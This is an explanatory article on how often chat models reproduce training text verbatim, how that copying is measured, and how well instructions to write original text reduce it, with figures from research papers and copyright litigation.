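# Telling chat models not to reproduce existing text: how much copying it prevents and what it costs

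## Verbatim copying by chat models and the instruction against it

A chat model is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers written requests in ordinary language. Developers train it on a very large body of text, mostly web pages, books and code. Occasionally an answer repeats a passage of that text word for word, even though the user didn't ask for it. Developers can counter this in several ways. The easiest is to instruct the model, in a sentence or two before or within the user's request, to write original text or not to output protected works.

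### How a training passage comes back

Chat products run on large language models, which handle text as tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. A sampling step picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which will probably rate "time" as the most likely token after "once upon a". Unless the developer has added a search tool, the model generates text without looking up sources. It uses only its weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model's probabilities reflected patterns in the training data.

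A passage that occurs many times in the training data leaves a strong trace in those numbers. To see why, Cooper and Grimmelmann cut such a passage into a beginning and a continuation. Every duplicate pairs the same continuation with the same beginning, so training makes that continuation more probable whenever the beginning appears. Over a long passage the effect compounds, because the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

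P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If each token in a run of fifty has a probability of 0.5, a model produces the full run about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about 60 percent of the time. Luck therefore almost never produces a long exact match, but when a model has learned a passage very well, an exact match can be its most probable output.

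Sampling usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce a copy one time and new text the next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) states that, for many works, there might be hundreds of outputs with no verbatim string of fifty tokens for every output that contains one. A single clean answer is therefore very little evidence that an instruction against copying works.

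### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

People use "memorization" loosely for everything from a model's knowledge of facts to its recital of a novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann define it more narrowly: a model has memorized a specific piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. This excludes a writer's general style and facts that the model can state in many ways. Some memorization in this sense is useful, such as the alphabetical list of the fifty US states.

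Memorization in this sense is in the model's weights, and the other terms describe its output. Extraction happens when a user deliberately gets a model to output a passage from its training data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers got Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, to produce all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, nearly verbatim.

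Regurgitation is the wider term, covering any output that repeats a training passage exactly or nearly exactly, whatever the user intended. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI, and its complaint included examples in which GPT-4 was given the opening of a *Times* article and continued with hundreds of words of the original, with only scattered changes. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that it is unclear from the complaint whether whoever wrote the prompts was trying to get copies. If so, the examples are also extraction. OpenAI replied that such prompting is misuse and not typical of its users.

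That reply raised the question of what typical users get. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, introduced the term "non-adversarial reproduction" for verbatim repetition of training text in answer to an ordinary request, one that serves some realistic task and that nobody designed to extract anything. They asked for a tutorial on setting up Nginx, a widely used web server, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote 1,024 consecutive characters of code that already stood on the web. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. These are the long cases, but shorter matches were routine, at roughly 7 to 15 percent of the text depending on the model. (Aerni and colleagues keep the word "regurgitation" for what an adversary extracts. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's wider sense, which is the more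 convenient one, non-adversarial reproduction is simply regurgitation that nobody was after.)

These categories exclude text that a model copies from the prompt. A chatbot given the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and asked to repeat it will do so, but as Cooper notes, this shows only that it follows instructions.

A model must have memorized a passage to regurgitate it, but it can memorize a passage without ever outputting it. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, though they acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect. Google's database holds every page of the books it scanned, but the company permanently withholds one page in ten from the snippets it shows searchers. An instruction against copying similarly aims to keep the user from seeing a passage that remains in the model's weights.

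### Why a copied passage matters

Someone who asks a chat model for an article will usually assume the text is new. If it contains an unattributed passage of someone else's writing, the user is responsible for it once they publish the article, and they have no easy way to notice it beforehand.

Copyright protects original expression but not facts or ideas. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that under US law the extent of protection depends on the kind of work. A news article that mainly conveys facts is protected only against verbatim copying, so anyone may report the same facts in other words. A novel is protected more broadly, and a text can infringe even after significant rewording if it takes over distinctive characters or the structure of the plot. An instruction that only stops word-for-word copying would therefore prevent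 most infringement of such news articles, but a smaller share of the infringement of novels.

Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model that has memorized a work is itself a "copy" of it under US copyright law. Haviv and colleagues dispute that technical memorization amounts to legal copying. They argue that successfully reconstructing a work from a model doesn't establish that the model is a copy, because the person reconstructing it supplies intent and prior knowledge. An instruction not to reproduce text has no bearing on this dispute, because it changes the model's outputs but not the model itself.

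Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what customers who build products on its Azure OpenAI service must do for the company to defend them against certain intellectual property claims over the model's output. Since December 2023, the customer's product must include an instruction directing the model to prevent copyright infringement, and the customer must have tested the product for output of third-party content. For journalism, writing assistance and other open-ended text generation, the customer must also switch on a filter for protected text, so Microsoft evidently doesn't regard the instruction as enough by itself.

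### What an instruction is, and what it is not

Most instructions not to reproduce existing text sit in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer or operator places before the user's messages. Microsoft also calls it a system message or metaprompt. It applies to every conversation in the product, and users often never see it. Users can also write "make it original" in their own requests. Both kinds of instruction are tokens at the start of the sequence and work by shifting the probabilities of the tokens that follow. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* advises developers to put safety instructions into the highest-priority message they send to the model.

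An output filter is separate software that checks the model's answer against a database of protected text and blocks the answer or cuts it short if it finds a match. It doesn't rely on the model to follow instructions, but it can only catch text that is in the database. Aerni and colleagues saw signs of such filters in 2024, when Google's Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned a "recitation" error instead of text and OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence.

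Unlike either of these, retraining changes the model's weights. A developer might remove duplicate passages from the training data and train the model again so that it memorizes less. This is expensive and requires access to the model and its training data. An instruction adds a few dozen tokens to each request, and anyone who can edit the system prompt can add one.

### What the instructions ask for

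Some of these instructions call for original text, and others forbid repeating existing text verbatim. The prompt that Aerni and colleagues tested does both. It makes "completely original" content the primary goal, then adds that someone who searches online for a few words of the answer should find no match. The second requirement is unusually concrete, and they wrote it to fit how they measured copying.

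Copyright instructions forbid the output of protected works. Microsoft's template instructs the model to politely refuse requests for books, lyrics, recipes, news articles or other protected content, and to include a short description or summary of the work. The instruction in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, is more detailed. It tells Claude not to reproduce lyrics, poems, or excerpts from articles or books, not even a single chorus or closing line. After declining once, Claude must also decline narrower versions of the request and offer to describe or analyze the work. Songs and poems first published before 1929 are exempt, but Claude must rely on its own knowledge of the date and decline if unsure. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that this passage was new in Fable 5.1. He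 doubted that the timing was a coincidence, because news had broken within days of the change that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in training data.

Both of these copyright instructions deal mainly with requests for a known work. Microsoft's ends with a blanket ban on violating copyright, but its practical directions apply only if the user makes such a request, and the person who wanted an Nginx tutorial did not. Microsoft also warns that an overly broad message can make a model refuse too often.

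The last kind of instruction, which is more about ideas than wording, is to aim for ideas that are both rare and good, in the hope that they will lead to unusual sentences.

An invented request makes the differences easier to see. A user wants a one-page handout on a fantasy novel from the 1990s for a book club, and adds that it should "start with how the book opens". With no instruction in place, the model might quote the novel's first lines from memory and carry on in the stock phrases of online reviews. An instruction could change this in several ways:

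- Asked to be original, the model might describe the opening scene in its own words and drop the stock phrases as well.
- A ban on verbatim repetition could lead to a close rewording, with the novel's sentences in their old order and a few words exchanged. No long string matches any more, though a reader who knows the book would recognize it at once.
- Under a copyright instruction the likely answer is a refusal to give the opening lines, with a summary of the first chapter in their place. The review phrases further down might well survive, since nobody asked for them and they belong to no famous work.
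- If the instruction calls for rare and good ideas, the handout might follow a minor character through the plot. It could still start with a quotation, because nothing in the instruction rules one out.

Aerni and colleagues tested instructions against copying because non-adversarial reproduction is unintentional, so one might expect that explicitly discouraging it would have a significant effect. In an extraction attack, someone is trying to get the passage out and will work around the system prompt. A user making an ordinary request just wants a tutorial or a handout, the developer would much prefer not to ship copied text, and most prose could be worded in many other ways that would serve equally well. Chat models already follow instructions about length, tone and format, so telling them not to copy should stop the copying, provided that a model can detect when it is copying.

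## What counts as reproduced text

To find out whether an instruction reduces copying, researchers need a rule for which parts of an output count as copied. No rule gets every case right, since wording can match a web page either because the model memorized that page or because many people use the same phrases. Published rates of copying differ by several orders of magnitude, largely because researchers used different rules and searched different bodies of text.

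### The overlap rate

The overlap rate, which Aerni and colleagues introduced, is the share of an output's characters that lie inside a string of at least 50 characters that also occurs verbatim in a reference corpus. Their corpus was a 10-terabyte collection of public web text. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each position i in the output, find the longest string that starts there and occurs anywhere in the corpus. Its length is Mᵢ.
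2. Find the longest piece of this string that also stands in the prompt, and subtract its length Pᵢ. This leaves Dᵢ = Mᵢ − Pᵢ.
3. For each character i, take all the matches that cover it and keep the largest discounted length: Rᵢ = max Dⱼ, over all j with j ≤ i < j + Mⱼ.
4. Divide the number of characters with Rᵢ ≥ 50 by the length n of the output:

overlap rate = (1/n) × Σ 1[Rᵢ ≥ 50]

In an invented example, a user types "Write three sentences about Cape Wren lighthouse and its keepers," and the model answers with the three sentences in the table. The sentences about the lighthouse's history and its beam each appear word for word on some website. The longest match for the sentence about the uncle is " and never told the".

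| Sentence | Characters | Longest match | Shared with prompt | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Wren lighthouse and its keepers have a long history. | 57 | 57 | 36 | 21 |
| The beam could be seen from more than twenty miles away. | 56 | 56 | 4 | 52 |
| My uncle painted its door green and never told the owners. | 58 | 19 | 5 | 14 |

The output has 173 characters, including the two spaces between sentences. Only the sentence about the beam reaches 50 characters after the discount, so the overlap rate is 56/173, or 32 percent. Without the discount, the rate would be 113/173, or 65 percent, because the sentence about the history would count too, even though most of it came from the user.

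The beam sentence loses four characters because the "e th" in "more than" also occurs in "Write three". Almost any two English texts share such a fragment, so in practice a match must be slightly longer than 50 characters to count.

Aerni and colleagues remove refusals and very short outputs before they average. An instruction that makes a model refuse more often therefore changes which outputs are averaged, and readers can't tell from a lower overlap rate how many requests went unanswered.

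### Three other measures

An output assembled from 60-character snippets of a dozen websites can have an overlap rate of 100 percent, and so can an output copied entirely from a single page. To distinguish these cases, Aerni and colleagues also record the longest matched string, the largest Rᵢ in the output. This would be about 60 characters for the assembled output and the full length of the text for the copied page. The longest match is better evidence of memorization than the overlap rate, since very long matches almost never occur by chance. But it does not reflect the rest of the output, so an original essay with one 300-character quotation scores worse than the output assembled from snippets.

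Other researchers match words instead of characters. The 11-gram overlap ratio is the share of an output's 11-grams (runs of eleven consecutive words) that also occur in the reference text. A 100-word output has 90 of them. If a model copies 100 words and changes one in the middle, 79 of the 90 still match. The ratio does not count copied phrases of ten words or fewer, so if the model changes every eleventh word, the ratio falls to zero even though 91 of the 100 words are copied.

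The extraction ratio belongs to tests in which a researcher gives the model the opening of a known text and compares the model's continuation with the real one. The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a score originally designed for grading machine-written summaries. It is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has ℓ words, and the two texts have m and n words, the balanced form of the score is

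ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (m + n)

The extraction ratio is the share of continuations that score above 0.5. Because the score allows gaps, a reworded copy can still count. A 100-word continuation with every third word replaced scores about 0.67, though it never matches the original for more than two words in a row. But if a model copies 37 words exactly and then writes 63 new ones, the copied run contributes only 0.37, and the continuation may well not count. The measure covers only the text that the researcher chose, so it would not have caught the Nginx code in the tutorial, because nobody was comparing the tutorial with that page.

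### The 50-character threshold on hard cases

Fifty characters is eight or nine words. Researchers who study extraction normally require 50 tokens, which Cooper puts at roughly 37 words, to rule out coincidence. Aerni and colleagues chose a shorter threshold because ordinary requests produce less copying than attacks do, and they regard 50 characters as a reasonable point between desirable and undesirable memorization. The overlap rate therefore includes much text that nobody would object to.

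For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which is exactly 50 characters long and appears online. Many people could have written it independently. GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f" (the 50-character cut splits the last word), which appears on only a handful of web pages. This match is much less likely to be a coincidence, but the string seems to come from an explanation of atomic clocks, and there aren't many ways to state that fact. A memorization researcher would take this match more seriously than the stock phrase, while a copyright lawyer might not care about either.

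Code raises a different problem, because copying it is often correct. Setting up an app with Socket.io, a library for live connections between a browser and a server, takes a few function calls that programmers generally write the same way. A higher threshold wouldn't exclude code. Aerni and colleagues looked at the longest matched string from each of nine models, and six of these strings contained code. They also found long snippets with variable names and comments that two programmers are unlikely to choose independently, so boilerplate doesn't explain all the matches.

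The overlap rate counts quotations in full, whether or not the model gives the source. One model reproduced the film line "I'm as mad as hell, and I'm not going to take this anymore!" A critic may legitimately quote this line and name the film, but it would still count as overlap. Aerni and colleagues found that models attribute some quotations correctly and others wrongly or not at all. An instruction not to reproduce existing text could therefore lower the overlap rate partly by removing quotations that the reader would have wanted.

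Changing one word can lower the measured rate of copying much more in a short passage than in a long one. In a 90-character sentence, replacing a word in the middle leaves two matches of a little over 40 characters each, which are too short to count, so the whole sentence goes from copied to original. In a 1,000-character passage, the same change leaves two matches of nearly 500 characters each, and the rate barely changes. To reduce the rate to zero in a long copied passage, a model would have to change about every eighth word.

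Aerni and colleagues also tested whether matched strings are more predictable than other text, as one would expect if many of them are stock phrases. They used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Pythia-70M, a small open model, scored 50-character snippets sampled from model-written texts. A lower score means more predictable text. The median was 281.9 for matched snippets and 369.6 for unmatched ones.

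Matched strings are somewhat more ordinary on average, but the average doesn't show whether a particular string is a cliché or a memorized passage. Pythia was trained on web text, so it may rate a string as predictable because the same page was in its training data. Human writing showed the same pattern with a wider gap (277.8 against 414.5), which suggests that low perplexity is typical of wording that recurs on the web, whether a person or a model writes it.

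### A reference corpus that ends in March 2022

The companies don't disclose what they trained these models on, so Aerni and colleagues used web text up to March 2022 as a stand-in. The models' training data extends later, to October 2023 for GPT-4o and April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If GPT-4o copied a blog post from 2023, the search would find no match and the text would be counted as original. The search would also miss text copied from books, licensed archives and anything else that wasn't on the public web. Aerni and colleagues therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on actual reproduction from the training data.

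This is a lower bound on matching text but not on memorization, since some matches would have arisen without it. One comparison gives a sense of how many. The researchers asked models for news articles about real events from before and after the end of the models' training data. The overlap rate for the later events was a little over half the rate for the earlier ones. A model can't have memorized reports of something that hadn't happened yet, so the rate for later events shows how much matching comes from the general language of news, including phrases memorized from older articles.

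The missing pages matter less when researchers compare the same model with and without an instruction, because they are missing from both measurements.

### Near-copies and text from the prompt

Exact matching misses copies with trivial differences. *How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. In the usual extraction test, a researcher gives a model 50 tokens of a text, generates the next 50 by taking the most probable token at each step, and checks whether they are identical to the original. Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, correctly continued the passage about Tom and Daisy being "careless people" except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a period, so the test does not count the output as extraction.

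Cooper and colleagues instead measure the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The exact text has a probability of 14.3 percent, the version with the ellipsis, at distance 1, has 14.8 percent, and another version, at distance 2, has 6.7 percent. The exact text alone would therefore appear in about one output in seven, while either it or one of these two variants would appear in more than one in three.

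The total probability that a model will produce a near-copy of a text is hard to compute. A single pass through the model gives the probability of one known text, but there are too many possible near-copies to list. Cooper and colleagues estimate the total with a form of beam search, a method that keeps only the most probable partial continuations at each step, and they find significantly more extraction risk than with exact matching.

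The overlap rate works well in the *Gatsby* case, since everything before the ellipsis still matches, but it works poorly when small changes are frequent. This is a particular problem when testing instructions not to copy, since a model could respond to one by closely rewording its source.

The opposite error is to count text as memorized when the model got it from the prompt. Cooper raises this problem with *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts). The researchers cut each book into excerpts, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, and asked the fine-tuned model 100 times to expand each summary in the author's style. They trimmed five-word stretches that appeared in the prompt, then counted any remaining run of five or more words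 that also occurred somewhere in the book.

Cooper uses an invented passage to show why the trimming isn't enough. Suppose the book says "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", and the summary mentions a hobbit named Frodo, his companion Sam, and their decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could produce the book's eight words from the summary alone. But all eight would count as memorized, because no five consecutive words of the phrase appear in the prompt. The overlap rate would avoid this mistake, because the phrase has only 36 characters and 18 of them (" down to the marsh") are subtracted as shared with the prompt. But since the discount removes only the longest shared piece, a longer sentence that a model assembled from several parts of the prompt could still count.

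Running the same procedure on books published after the model's training would show how often this happens, because any apparent memorization of those books must be false. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has no such negative control. It does report that fine-tuning GPT-4o only on synthetic stories raised its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 percent. The longest exact match was 18 words both before and after fine-tuning, so it is doubtful that the higher score reflects more memorized text. Cooper accepts the paper's long matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine extraction but objects to the coverage percentages.

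Leakage should be a minor issue for prompts as short as "Write a tutorial about setting up an Nginx server". It would matter much more in a test where users paste in a document and ask for a summary or an edit.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million chats

According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on September 4 in the news publishers' lawsuits over ChatGPT's training data, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012 percent. OpenAI repeated the count in a brief of October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This figure seems to contradict the research of Aerni and colleagues, who found that 7 to 15 percent of model output overlapped with the web. Three of the models they tested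 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) are also at issue in the litigation.

The researchers' figure is a share of characters, while OpenAI's is a share of conversations. A fairer comparison uses the lengths of the matches. About 2.5 percent of the outputs that Aerni and colleagues collected contained a matched string 100 characters long, and about 0.01 percent contained one 1,000 characters long.

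The minimum length for a match could explain some of the difference. OpenAI doesn't state a minimum alongside its count, but the lengths it reports narrow the possibilities. The longest matches with news articles were 29 and 43 words. In the parallel cases over books, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed the same day, reports 14 verbatim or near-verbatim passages in the same logs, 12 of them 32 words or shorter. The expert's rule for books therefore can't have required more than 32 words, or about 190 characters.

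Suppose the expert used a similar limit for news. In the researchers' data, even 1,000-character matches appeared in one output in 10,000, while OpenAI's 24 instances come to about one conversation in 830,000. If the chats had been like the researchers' prompts and the expert had searched the whole web, a limit of 190 characters or less should have produced at least 80 times as many matches, and a limit of 100 characters about 20,000 times as many. So the length limit leaves most of the gap between the two rates unexplained.

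I think the main reason is what each side searched for.

Aerni and colleagues counted a match with any page in their web corpus, whereas OpenAI's expert searched only for the plaintiffs' works. The Nginx code would not count in OpenAI's search, because no plaintiff claims it. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that more than 10.8 million works are at issue. At an assumed 5,000 characters each, they would total about 54 gigabytes, or half a percent of the researchers' corpus.

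Models are also unlikely to have memorized many of these articles. The *Times* published two-thirds of its works at issue before 1981, and old newspaper articles seldom have the many online duplicates that lead a model to memorize a text. According to OpenAI, its expert prompted the models on 710 randomly chosen works, and none of the more than 68,000 outputs contained a regurgitated passage.

PPC Land describes a matching rule that the publishers in the case use to identify articles the defendants copied. Under this rule, 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the defendants' copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. The 24 instances are not based on this rule.

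The logs also come from a product with safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and screens their outputs with a Bloom filter, a compact index for checking whether a string is probably on a list. OpenAI filled this list with sequences that its own tests had found prone to regurgitation. The expert therefore counted only the copies that got past these safeguards.

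The artificial prompts used in the research probably explain little of the overlap. Aerni and colleagues also analyzed 72,839 replies from two public collections of real conversations and found similar overlap rates, though they kept only English replies of at least 500 characters.

The publishers dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, replaced about 10 percent of the logs they had requested, and applied over 19 billion redactions with an AI tool. A redaction in the middle of a copied passage could hide the match. The motion was still pending in September 2026. However, according to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts calculated rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent. Even if defects in the sample had hidden 99 of every 100 copies, the true rate would be one conversation in about 8,300, far below the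 one output in 40 that contained a 100-character match in the research.

OpenAI's count of 24 instances in 20 million chats is too low to be of much use for testing an instruction. A researcher would need about 20 million more chats, with the instruction in place, just to distinguish a halving from chance. The overlap rate is high enough to compare across a few hundred prompts, but much of the text it counts is stock phrases, quotations and routine code.

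## Average and worst-case copying when a model is told to be original

Aerni and colleagues (2024, published at ICLR 2025) tested an originality instruction on ordinary requests. They first measured how much eleven chat models copied with no system prompt, then repeated part of the experiment with two system prompts. The originality instruction made the models copy much less on average, but they still produced a few very long copies.

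### Copying without a system prompt

The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 prompts for 15 writing tasks: five creative, five expository (explaining or informing) and five argumentative. Most of the prompts came from four tasks, with 1,000 story ideas from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, 1,000 questions from r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, 726 requests for film reviews and 750 for book reviews. The other eleven tasks, such as satires, travel blog posts, tutorials and recommendation letters, had 20 prompts each.

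Three of the models came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic, three from Meta and two from Google. Each model answered the prompts of the large tasks once and the other 220 prompts five times, which produced about 4,600 answers per model and about 50,000 in total. The researchers then removed refusals and searched their web corpus for matches.

The mean overlap rate ranged from about 7 percent for the Gemini models to just over 15 percent for Claude 3 Opus. Every Claude and Llama model was above 10 percent. These averages weight all tasks equally, whether a task has 20 prompts or 1,000, so they depend heavily on which tasks are included. Expository writing had 3 to 10 times as much overlap as creative writing, depending on the model. Encyclopedia articles averaged more than 27 percent, while half of the stories for r/WritingPrompts contained no match.

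Expository subjects leave less freedom of wording, but overlap is higher for news events from before the end of the training data than for later ones, which suggests that memorization also contributes.

How randomly the model sampled tokens made almost no difference to overlap. Overlap was only marginally higher at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, than at 0.7, the temperature used for the main results.

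### How much people copy on the same tasks

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues ran the same search on human writing: 1,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts, 1,000 explanations from r/explainlikeimfive and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. People posted all of it after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned from it.

The human texts had a median overlap rate of zero on all three tasks, so at least half of the texts for each task contained no match of 50 characters. Among the models, only the GPT family had a median of zero, and only for stories. The other model medians were as high as 7.5 percent.

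The film reviews are an outlier, with a median of zero but a mean of over 7 percent, which is within the models' range. The researchers traced the 135 reviews with at least 80 percent overlap and found that 101 copied older IMDb reviews and 21 copied reviews from other websites. They attributed the high mean to this plagiarism.

That can't be the whole explanation. The 135 reviews are about 3 percent of the sample, so even if every character in them were copied, they would add only about 3 points to the mean. The other 4 points or more must come from reviews with less overlap, whose sources the researchers didn't trace. Some of these may be partly plagiarized, and others may quote the film or use stock reviewing phrases. Text pasted from the web makes human writing look less original than it is, so Aerni and colleagues expect the true gap between people and models to be wider than they measured.

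### The longest copies

Average copying is the mean overlap rate over all outputs. Worst-case copying refers to the rare outputs that contain very long copied strings. The table gives the longest string that each model copied without a system prompt.

| Model | Characters copied | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,170 | Encyclopedia article about black holes |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,024 | Tutorial on setting up an Nginx server |
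| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 833 | Encyclopedia article about water |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 699 | Tutorial on building a program with Tkinter |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 699 | Tutorial on building a program with Tkinter |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 660 | Tutorial on computer vision |
| GPT-4o | 605 | Tutorial on the transformer architecture |
| GPT-4o mini | 513 | Tutorial on computer vision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 401 | News article about gravitational waves |
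| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 237 | Tutorial on building a chat application |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 219 | Tutorial on computer vision |

All of these requests are expository, and all the strings from tutorials are code. The two Llama models that each copied 699 characters copied the same example program. Nobody would sue over much of this material. Carlini (2025), a co-author of the 2024 test, similarly writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that almost everything his earlier extraction attacks on ChatGPT recovered was dull boilerplate that appeared in many places on the web.

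More recent work confirms that ordinary prompts occasionally produce long copies. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose full training data is public, so they didn't need a stand-in for it. They prompted each model with natural sentences that were not in its training data. Between 0.4 and 2.8 percent of the outputs contained a copied string of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 150 to 200 characters. The rate was higher when the prompt resembled the training data, and the models often followed such prompts with boilerplate from the same genre, such as an open-access license notice after an academic sentence. These were base models, which are not trained as chatbots, and Barmina and colleagues warn against applying the results to chat models without testing.

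Long copies can also be much rarer. *Mimir* (2026) describes a language model with fewer than two billion parameters, trained on data that its developers had permission to use. In an audit using 1,000 ordinary prompts in English and Danish, there was one match of 50 tokens or more in each of two parts of the training data and none in the rest.

### Why the average and the worst case can diverge

Long copies are too rare to affect the average much. Suppose that answers are 3,000 characters long and that one in 10,000 contains a copy of 1,000 characters, about the rate Aerni and colleagues found. That copy gives its answer an overlap rate of 33 percent, but it adds only about 0.003 percentage points to the mean across all 10,000 answers, which is 7 to 15 percent. The mean would therefore be almost the same whether an instruction eliminated every copy of this length or none.

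Short matches, many of them stock phrases, account for most of the mean overlap rate. They are easy to avoid because there are usually other ways to say the same thing. An instruction that only made a model vary its stock phrases could therefore halve the rate without removing any long copies.

Averages can mislead in the same way when researchers measure what a model has memorized. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 70B memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3, a collection of books in its training data. Yet the model memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The researchers could extract less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, which is close to the average.

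Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the user's concern. A teacher who wants handouts free of clichés cares about the average. A publisher worried about a lawsuit, or a hospital worried about patient records, needs to know the worst case, since one long copy may be enough to cause trouble. Carlini says he measures the worst case in his attacks because he studies privacy, and he advises lawyers not to infer a general rate of copying from the results.

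### The two system prompts

The originality instruction is the two-sentence prompt in which Aerni and colleagues ask for "completely original" text that no web search would match.

The other system prompt, which they call the assistant prompt, is a long set of general directions. They adapted it from the one Anthropic used for Claude 3 Opus in July 2024, changing the names to match each model, so that GPT-4o, for example, was identified as GPT, created by OpenAI. The prompt includes the current date and the model's knowledge cutoff date, along with instructions to answer simple questions briefly and open-ended ones thoroughly, to take care with controversial topics, and to warn of possible errors when giving details about obscure subjects. It contains no request for original text.

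Chat products normally run with prompts like this second one, so the results show how much copying their users might see. They also give some idea of how much a system prompt unrelated to copying affects it.

To save money, the researchers left out the four largest tasks (the stories, the simple explanations and both kinds of review). The remaining 11 tasks had 20 prompts each. Each model answered every prompt five times under each system prompt, which gave 1,100 answers per model and about 12,000 across all eleven models for each system prompt.

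None of the four omitted tasks was among the seven with the most overlap, so the starting rates are higher than in the full experiment. More seriously, Aerni and colleagues wanted to know whether prompting could close the gap between models and people, but they dropped stories, explanations and film reviews, the only tasks for which they had human texts. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model given the instruction copies as little as a person does.

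### The fall in average copying

The originality instruction had the largest effect on the Llama 3.1 models, whose mean overlap rate fell from around 16 percent to around 6 percent. In a 3,000-character answer, that would be a drop from 480 copied characters to 180, or from eight or nine short matches to three. Overlap rates for the GPT and Claude models fell less, but each fell by at least 3 percentage points. For a model that starts at 15 percent, a 3-point fall removes only a fifth of the overlap.

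The assistant prompt also reduced copying slightly but consistently. Aerni and colleagues do not explain why. Almost any detailed system prompt may move a model away from its most common phrasing, or the directions about length may have changed what the answers contained.

Some of the originality instruction's effect may come from having any system prompt at all. Aerni and colleagues found the instruction "often more effective" than the assistant prompt, so for some models its advantage must have been small or absent. They also never combined the two, so their results don't show what happens when a developer adds two sentences about originality to an assistant prompt that already contains several paragraphs of other directions. The gain could be smaller than the figures above suggest.

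The researchers tried only one originality instruction, so a different wording might work better or worse. *ParaPO* (2025) found that a reminder not to regurgitate had a weaker effect on the open chat model Tulu, whose copying score for web text fell only from 19.9 to 16.1.

### Long copies under both prompts

The assistant prompt reduced matches of moderate length, but matches of more than about 100 characters were as common as without a system prompt. The originality instruction did reduce these longer matches, and it shortened the longest one. Under both prompts, models still sometimes copied strings of 600 to 700 characters, about the length of a hundred words of prose.

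Aerni and colleagues sum this up by saying that the long tail "remains largely unaffected". That is a fair description of the assistant prompt, but it understates the effect of the originality instruction, which by their own account helped with long matches too. They show that the instruction doesn't eliminate long copies, which is the result that matters to someone who needs a guarantee.

The paper doesn't identify which strings the models still copied when told to be original. Tutorial code is an obvious candidate, because without a system prompt, the longest copies from four of the eleven models were code from tutorials, each between 605 and 699 characters long.

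The shorter maximum is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on a handful of answers. The longest match in a set of answers tends to grow with the size of the set, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person on one street. Let F(L) be the share of answers whose longest match has at most L characters. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of n answers contains a match longer than L is

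P(at least one) = 1 − F(L)ⁿ

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a formula of this form to predict the riskiest query a deployed model will receive.

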